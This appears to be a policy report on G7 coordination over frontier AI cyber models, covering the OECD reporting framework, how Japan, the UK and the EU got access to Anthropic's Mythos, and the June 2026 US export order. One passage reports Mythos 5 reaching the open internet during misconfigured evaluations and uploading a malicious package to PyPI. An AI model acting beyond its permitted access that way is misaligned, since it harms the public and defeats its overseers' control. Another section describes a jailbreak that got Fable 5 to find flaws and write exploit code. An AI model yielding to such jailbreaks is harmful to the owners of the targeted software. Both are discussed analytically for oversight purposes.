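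The digital ministers rely mainly on a voluntary scheme for information from developers. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its 2023 summit in Japan, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By that December, ministers had adopted guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping to develop technical standards. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, count 57 countries in the process's wider group of supporters.

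The code had no way to show whether companies followed it. At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire and launched it in February 2025. In it, companies and other organisations describe how they test their systems, handle incidents, protect information and govern their AI work, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, but none came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and only one focused on particular models. A finance ministry could learn from most of the reports how a developer manages risk in general, but probably not what the developer's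 newest model could do to a bank.

Participation and most disclosures are voluntary. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and renew the report every year. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. Including an organisation on its public list does not mean that the OECD endorses it or certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation whose information turns out to be inaccurate or whose conduct contradicts its report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem.

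The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May, the day before the digital ministers met, and the ministers commended it in their declaration. The new version separates respondents into those that build models, those that build applications on them and those that use the applications. Each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role, so a bank that uses a chatbot no longer has to work through questions about training a model. The OECD also simplified the form for small firms and added questions on AI agents, which can plan and act with little human supervision.

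The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes several questions relevant to the problem that Mythos raised. It asks whether an organisation has set capability thresholds, for example for cyberattacks, above which it requires extra safeguards. It also asks whether national AI institutes take part in testing, who can receive reports of vulnerabilities, and how the organisation develops and tests patches. Many questions are now answered by ticking boxes, which should make reports easier to compare. But a developer would tick the same box whether an institute tested a model for an afternoon or for six weeks.

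The questions on patching also deal mainly with an organisation's own AI systems, but finance ministers were worried about a model that finds flaws in other companies' software. Organisations also could not include details of an unpatched flaw, because the OECD publishes the reports in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential data.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by its launch. The list in OECD (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic and Google are absent, although Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names both among the companies that reported in the first round. This does not mean they have left the scheme, since organisations can submit at any time. But when ministers praised the revised framework, the developer of the model that most worried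 their finance colleagues had not publicly pledged to use it, which shows the limits of a voluntary system.

### Who does what at home

The G7 groups depend on national bodies with different powers. The table gives the usual arrangement, though the details vary by country.

| National body | Its question about a frontier model | What it can usually do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Could an attack stop payments or cause a loss of confidence? | Set rules for banks, check their defences, lend in a crisis | Authority over most software makers |
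| Digital ministries | How should developers manage and report risks? | Propose AI laws, run voluntary schemes | A role in handling a live incident |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Which flaws will attackers use, and how can organisations fix them? | Issue warnings, advise, help victims | Detailed knowledge of how payments depend on each other |
| AI institutes | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Test models that developers share with them | The power to demand access |

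Four G7 groups deal with AI and cybersecurity, but none of them is specifically for AI institutes. The digital ministers planned to reach the institutes through the institutes' own international network. The finance ministers did not mention the institutes in their May texts, although the UK's institute had produced the most useful public test of Mythos Preview.

National governments also divide the subjects differently from the G7. In France, Roland Lescure is the minister for the economy, finance, and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty. A French government decree (2025) placed Le Hénanff under him as a junior minister. The digital ministers met in the finance ministry's building, and Lescure and Le Hénanff signed the introduction to the press kit. France was as well placed as any host to connect the two tracks. But ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, is part of the prime minister's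 services, so even in France no single minister controls the whole subject.

Japan divides the work among more ministries. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama had argued in the finance track in May for access to frontier models, but she was not at the digital meeting, where Japan's three representatives came from industry, digital policy and communications. The declaration they agreed to contains nothing on access, though Japan may have preferred to save the question for the leaders' summit.

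The United States also sent different officials to the two tracks. The Treasury represents the country in finance meetings, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, attended the digital meeting. Other governments with questions about Mythos therefore had at least two American offices to ask, besides Anthropic.

### One flaw in seven countries

A hypothetical case illustrates this division. A Canadian software company makes a payment program that banks in all seven G7 countries use. An American bank can use a restricted model, and the Canadian company has allowed the bank to examine the program's code. Using the model, the bank finds a flaw that would let an attacker alter payment instructions.

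The American bank tells the Canadian company about the flaw. Both would normally keep the details secret until a patch is ready, so that attackers do not learn them first. The model's developer may also know, depending on its contract with the bank. At this stage two or three private companies know about the flaw, and governments may not.

The Canadian company then tells Canada's cybersecurity agency. The agency has channels for warning its foreign counterparts and would probably use them, but the declaration of 27 May does not require it to do so or set a time limit. The Cyber Expert Group learns of the flaw only if a financial authority reports it. Digital ministers have no part in the response. The AI institutes may not be told, although they could help determine whether a publicly available model could find the same flaw, in which case attackers may soon find it too.

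Only the Canadian company can write the patch. Canada may be able to order it to act, depending on Canadian law, but the other governments mostly cannot. EU and British laws give financial authorities some powers over technology suppliers designated as critical to finance, but this company may not be one of them. Each country's supervisors can tell their banks to install the patch once it exists. Until then, they can tell banks to switch the program off, but that would stop the payments the supervisors are trying to protect.

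The company may want to run the model on its repaired code to check that the patch works and that no similar flaw remains. To do so, it needs its own access to the model, which no G7 group can grant.

Suppose the company takes 14 days to write the patch and releases it as soon as it is ready, with no earlier warning. A slow bank then needs 20 days to test and install it, finishing on day 34. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, and with a frontier model they might have a working attack by day 15. The bank would then be exposed for 19 days.

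A supervisor could shorten this exposure by telling the bank on day 7 that an urgent patch was coming, without describing the flaw. The bank could reserve staff and prepare its test systems. If it then installed the patch in five days, it would be exposed for only four days.

However, early warning increases the risk of a leak. Suppose one public body in each of the seven countries knows the details of a vulnerability, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 7 per cent. If four bodies in each country know, it rises to about 25 per cent. Someone has to decide which bodies need the details and which only need to know that a patch is coming.

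No G7 group decides when a government that learns of a software flaw should tell the other six, or whether banks should get advance notice. The cybersecurity agencies can exchange technical information, and the Cyber Expert Group can discuss the danger to payments. The choice becomes harder if hospitals use the same program, because financial authorities would want banks to have priority and a cybersecurity agency might reasonably disagree. If each country decided for itself and one published a warning two days early, attackers everywhere could read it.

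### Separate tracks or a joint one

Separate tracks have advantages. Cybersecurity agencies protect hospitals, power grids and telephone networks as well as banks, and a group led by finance ministries might give banks too much attention. Supervisors hold confidential information about individual banks' weaknesses and have good reason to limit who sees it. A dispute in one track also need not delay another. Finance ministers could back the Cyber Expert Group's work without waiting for the digital ministers, who spent months negotiating a declaration in which energy was a sticking point.

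Finance and digital ministries have the strongest case for working together where they need the same information. Finance ministers wanted their experts to map the risks of frontier AI, while digital ministers wanted risk assessments that governments could compare. Both tasks depend on testing the same few models, with the agreement of the same companies. If each ministry asks separately, developers may receive several different requests from one government, and ministries may not share useful results with each other. A joint request would be harder to misunderstand or put off, though companies could still refuse it.

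G7 finance and energy ministers had already worked across tracks, issuing a joint communiqué in March. Finance and digital ministers could have held a similar meeting on AI without permanently merging their tracks.

A meeting of ministers would be too slow to deal with the Canadian flaw, though. For that, the Cyber Expert Group and the Cybersecurity Working Group need an agreed procedure, with a named contact in each country and a rule on when banks receive advance notice. Separate tracks are defensible for making policy, where specialists need time and some privacy, but much less so for an incident in which a few days decide whether a bank is exposed. In May, ministers could have asked the two groups to write this procedure without first settling who may use Mythos.

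## How Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union sought access to Mythos

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, and the ones it named were all American. Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union obtained access over the next five months, each in a different way and none through a G7 meeting. Japan's finance minister negotiated with the US Treasury so that Japanese banks could use the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it, and the European Commission asked Anthropic directly for access.

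### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 named partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Mythos. A source cited in Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*, a Romanian report from April, said that Bank of America and JPMorganChase had both taken part from the start.

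Participants could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, and simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

The programme involved little formal reporting. Partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would publish what it had learned within 90 days (by 6 July). The launch announcement mentioned no duty to tell a government or financial supervisor about a flaw. National rules usually require banks to report serious incidents, but a flaw that nobody has exploited may not count as one. A supervisor might therefore not know that a bank in its country had found a dangerous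 flaw in widely used software.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 that already had access. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many software vendors. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small bank would rarely qualify by this measure, even if its defences were weak.

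Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays a Financial Times report, lists Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among their home countries. Organisations in those G7 members therefore received access, but their governments may not have. Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the expansion, but did not say whether the government had approved the list of participants.

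On 6 October, Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access and moved Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams can apply for the level that suits their work, so a bank can now ask for access without a finance minister's help, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

| Who sought access | Whom they asked | What they received | What other governments could learn |
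|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's finance minister | The US Treasury | Use access to Mythos Preview for the government and some financial institutions, 2 June | The regulator considered sharing information with foreign authorities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic | Evaluation access to Mythos Preview, by April | The institute published its test results |
| European Commission | Anthropic | Access to Mythos 5 for the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed on 10 September | No findings yet when the Commission confirmed the tests |
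| European Central Bank supervisors | Euro-area banks | The banks' own assessments of the risk; no reported access to the model | No published findings |

### Japan negotiates with the US Treasury

Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama treated access to Mythos as a matter between governments and discussed the model with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 11 and 12 May. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she said the Treasury had recently made considerable progress on protocols with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the United States was moving towards sharing what it learned with Japan. Bessent promised the Japanese government and financial institutions access within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*.

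Japan's three largest banks also wanted access to Mythos. Toru Nakashima, president of the group that owns Sumitomo Mitsui Banking, said on 13 May that his company was doing its best to find weaknesses without Mythos, as Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports. A working group of 36 organisations, set up by Japan's bank regulator, was due to hold its first meeting the next day. CNA's *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* lists the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI among its members. The regulator could question the developers and the banks together before Japan had access to the model.

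Bessent had already promised Japan access when Katayama proposed access for like-minded countries at the G7 meeting in Paris on 18 May. Japan received it when Anthropic expanded access on 2 June, about a week later than promised. Katayama had agreed to coordinate the timing of the announcement, and she told reporters that night that the government and some financial institutions now had access, according to the Financial Services Agency transcript. She declined to name the institutions or say how many there were, citing their private contracts with Anthropic, and said the government had paid nothing.

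Katayama described Anthropic as "a private company, at least in principle", and added that the government might be taking a leading role. She supposed that the American side had needed to settle questions about defence and classified information. Bessent had in effect promised a delivery date for a private company's product. This suggests that the Treasury had some influence over Anthropic's list, but does not prove that it could order the company to add a bank.

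The banks had access but were not necessarily using the model yet. Katayama did not know on 2 June when work would begin, and on 16 June she told reporters that Japan was still setting up a testing environment, the Financial Services Agency transcript shows. By then, a US export order had led Anthropic to suspend access, which Japan had had for less than two weeks. In a 30 June notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the US government had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day.

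Japan had other suppliers by that time. On 29 May, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Katayama that the company would offer certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government, according to the Financial Services Agency. On 24 June, Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave Japan's three largest banks access to CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches.

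Katayama liked Google's offer partly because the company has data centres in Japan. According to the Financial Services Agency transcript of 24 June, she said that banks had worried about sending their source code abroad and that some other companies' terms allowed temporary storage of customer data. Having three suppliers made Japanese banks less exposed to one company's decisions, but all three are American, so a US restriction could still affect them all.

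### The UK tests the model

AISI was able to test Mythos early enough to publish results in April, when most other governments had to rely on Anthropic's account. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports only that the institute was "allowed to test" the model, which suggests that the company gave permission. The detailed terms do not appear to be public. British law gave AISI no power to demand a model from a developer, so the arrangement was almost certainly voluntary, and Anthropic could refuse or delay the next request.

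The voluntary arrangement still helped other countries because AISI published its results. The Italian or Canadian finance minister could read an independent assessment without negotiating with Anthropic or the US government. But British banks needed access to Mythos itself to search their own software for vulnerabilities.

Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, told Bloomberg Television in mid-April that some British financial institutions would receive Mythos the following week. The Bulgarian outlet Investor.bg reported the interview in *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic заедно с ръководителите на банките*. If Anthropic kept to that schedule, British banks had the model more than a month before Japanese ones.

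Katayama later described a disclosure about access for the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as one of the complications for Washington. Her remark suggests that existing security ties may have affected the order in which countries received access, but she gave no details.

### The EU waits until September

In April, the European Central Bank (ECB) was gathering information about Mythos so that it could question banks about their readiness. It planned to do this through its regular contact with bank staff, without an emergency meeting like the one held in Washington, according to Insider.gr's *Ανησυχία και στην ΕΚΤ για το Mythos της Anthropic*, which cites Reuters. Investor.bg, citing Bloomberg, later reported that the ECB would hold a call with the banks' chief risk officers.

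European banks were still waiting for access to Mythos, so such a call could show how worried they were but not much about the model. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said all institutions should have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse, Antena 3 reported.

The Commission and the European Parliament put pressure on Anthropic in May. Thirty members of the Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen asking for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports a warning from Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier that the Commission would make sure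 it received access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

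ENISA could not yet use the model because the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source as saying that the two sides still had to agree on terms. According to heise online, the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. Japanese banks had a similar concern about their source code. Anthropic, for its part, had to trust users to keep the model secure.

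On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic had released the model to approved partners in June. The confirmation came about 100 days after the offer, and the US export controls account for less than three weeks of the delay. ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber earlier. The faster access to GPT-6 Astra suggests that the EU's own preparations don't explain the whole delay with Anthropic, although the two companies may have set different conditions.

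The Commission's new powers may have helped ENISA get access. The AI Act's obligations for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, and confirmation came less than six weeks later. But the talks had been going on since May, and the Commission has not said whether the law changed Anthropic's position. Whether it did matters for the next model, because a developer can withdraw voluntary access but would risk penalties if it ignored a valid legal demand.

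### Does selective release give banks a head start?

Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because it could not yet reliably block dangerous uses. A bank and a criminal may both ask the model to find a flaw, and a safeguard has to block only the criminal. At launch, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. By June, it still knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough for general release.

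The company also wanted to give defenders time. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft post leaked before the launch warned of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. ECB President Christine Lagarde was worried about the model and praised the company for holding it back.

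Some early fixes support the argument for a head start. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a way to combine several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers had patched both problems before Anthropic described them in April. Banks that installed the patches benefited even without access to Mythos. Selective release helps much less with software written for a single bank, because outsiders usually cannot examine it.

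The head start also gives a bank less time to search for flaws than it seems to. Suppose a bank receives the model 26 weeks before attackers have something similar. Setting up a secure test environment takes four weeks, and a suspension takes up another three. If each flaw then takes eight weeks to confirm, repair and patch, the bank has only 11 weeks to search. Any flaws it finds later will still be unpatched when attackers get their own model. Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Its June announcement gave the number of serious flaws that partners had found, but not the number they had repaired, which would have been a better measure of protection.

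In October, months after Japan gained access to Mythos, its banks still had to interrupt services because of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. MUFG Bank halted some online transactions, Mizuho Bank carried out emergency maintenance, and several regional banks suspended services. Jiji Press' *Japan Banks, Other Firms Take Precautionary Measures over PHP Flaw* does not connect the flaws with AI, and no bank reported an attack. The incident is a limited test of the benefits of early access, and the model may have helped the banks fix other flaws. In May, the regulator had advised banks to be ready to suspend systems, and that preparation was probably more useful during the incident than access to Mythos.

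Nagel's objection, that some banks would get the protection before others, is harder to answer. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access or were due to receive it, which is at most 0.1 per cent of that number. The first banks to benefit were large and already had strong security teams. Wider access would help smaller banks, but it would also give attackers more organisations from which to steal access to the model. Giving priority to small banks' suppliers would spread the benefits with less of that risk, if the suppliers had enough staff to act on the results.

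### How far supervisors depend on the developer

In April, supervisors outside the United States depended heavily on Anthropic's own statements about Mythos. Japan later received information through the US Treasury, but the Treasury had obtained at least some of it from the developers. AISI's test gave all of them an assessment from outside the company, and ENISA's work from September could provide another.

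Independent testing reduces this dependence but does not end it, because the developer usually decides which version a tester receives and when. ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web reported that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA was testing. A test with safeguards on shows what an approved user can do, while a test with them off is closer to what an attacker could do after stealing the model or bypassing its protections. A bank supervisor could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a report that left out which test the agency had run.

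Some of the information supervisors need exists only inside the company that developed the model. On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of how four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An outside tester with an exact copy of the model might never have discovered this. Supervisors therefore need developers to report incidents promptly, as well as let public bodies test their models.

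Supervisors can also check Anthropic's claims by asking banks that use Mythos how many of the reported flaws were real and how long the repairs took. Each bank sees only its own systems, and its contracts may limit what it can share, but comparing answers from several banks would make a misleading claim easier to spot.

In October, US and European regulators were questioning banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). Supervisors do not need access to Mythos to check whether a bank has installed its patches and can restore its payment systems from backups.

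## The US export order and the Evian summit, June 2026

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. That Friday, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to either one, and the company switched both off for everyone. The G7 leaders' summit opened the following Monday at Evian, on the French shore of Lake Geneva.

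The export order was hard to reconcile with an executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The executive order, dated 2 June, told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The American law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models.

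### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, uses to inform a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

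Lutnick imposed the restriction by letter, and it covered two models made by one company. Some accounts describe the letter as an executive order. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, wrote that Trump had signed an executive order barring anyone connected to other G7 members from America's best AI models. Legal analyses by Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and others show that this is wrong. Trump's executive order of 2 June created the voluntary framework. The letter was private, so allied governments could not read its terms until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, the second day of the summit.

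Lutnick required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. A re-export sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user within the same foreign country. The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

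A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. If a Japanese bank had a subsidiary incorporated in New York, Anthropic could still have served an American analyst there, or a Japanese analyst with a green card. It would have needed a licence to serve a Japanese colleague in the same office on a temporary work visa, and another to serve the parent bank in Tokyo. If the American analyst had logged in from the Tokyo head office, that might also have counted as an export, because the letter covered every destination as well as every foreign person.

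Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to obey was to switch the models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

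The UK lost access along with everyone else, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The institute's evaluation access did not entitle British users to keep using the model.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, and the countries of concern include China and Russia, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). But he applied the licence requirement worldwide, including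 to allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

It is uncertain whether these powers cover the ordinary use of a model. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the answer is sent to Paris, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Sending the weights abroad would fit the usual idea of an export, but remote use fits it poorly. The bureau itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

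Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could reply that access to a model gives away the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Skilled engineers can sometimes recover the original source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. If that risk does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

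Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, found the government's authority more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer containing working attack code might qualify. This argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest.

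As far as is publicly known, no court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with little to decide. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities, whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

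In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the bureau can issue an is-informed letter without their formal agreement. The State Department, which is responsible for relations with allies, therefore had no guaranteed say in an order that cut them off.

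### A disputed security flaw

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak had made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names from the company's test of the attack code could reproduce the demonstration, including Anthropic's own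 small model Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the company improved them. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". No public version of that evaluation appears to exist, so on the published evidence Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak.

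The government still had some reason to take a small jailbreak seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using capabilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. A small jailbreak may be the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would enable a wide range of attacks at once.

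The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A jailbreak that criminals were already using to cripple a banking system would require an immediate response. With such a scale, the 12 June dispute would at least have been about a score that other governments could check.

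### How Washington lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June and withdrew them on 30 June.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions approved | Still off |
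| 30 June | Controls withdrawn; Anthropic still coordinating with the government on other partners | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Access restored, but the EU still seeking it | General public again |

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed the approved companies and government agencies, whose foreign employees could also use the model. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 even though the French government could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

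Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A bank that uses Fable 5 to debug its own software will therefore get help from Opus 4.8 more often, so a control aimed at attackers also slightly hinders defenders.

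The withdrawal on 30 June came with conditions. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set out no criteria for using that power, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

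Anthropic also offered the US government more access for evaluations. Designated agencies would get early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and its threat reports before publication. Anthropic made no comparable promise to the other G7 governments. It wrote that the arrangement might become the beginnings of a template for global coordination, but in June it mainly widened the gap between what Washington and its allies knew about the next model.

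Lifting the export controls did not immediately restore access for Anthropic's foreign partners. On 30 June the company was still coordinating with the government over access for the remaining domestic and international members of Glasswing. Anthropic had good reason to keep consulting the government, since Lutnick could reimpose the controls with another letter.

Washington could also influence a release without an export order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved partners, and called the restriction short-term. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, which may make it hard for companies to treat that route as voluntary.

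### The trusted partners talks

The models were still off when the leaders arrived at Evian. Lutnick had travelled with Trump, and at the opening dinner on 15 June representatives of several countries asked him about wider access to advanced American models. Three diplomatic sources described the talks to Reuters (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). The idea was to let chosen "trusted partners" use restricted models, and one source said the partners could be countries or companies.

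That choice would have affected who selected the organisations that received a model. If the partners were countries, an allied government could decide which of its banks, hospitals and software suppliers most needed one, but Washington would have to trust that government's judgement and the security of organisations US officials had never examined. If the partners were companies, US officials could vet each one, but they might favour large firms with American business, and a finance ministry would have no more influence than before. Either way, Anthropic would still have to agree, because an export licence permits a company to supply a product but does not require it to.

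Semafor reports that US officials were already concerned that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is a US ally, and its president attended the summit. The case suggests that the US government would have wanted to vet individual companies even in friendly countries, which makes a scheme based on countries alone less likely.

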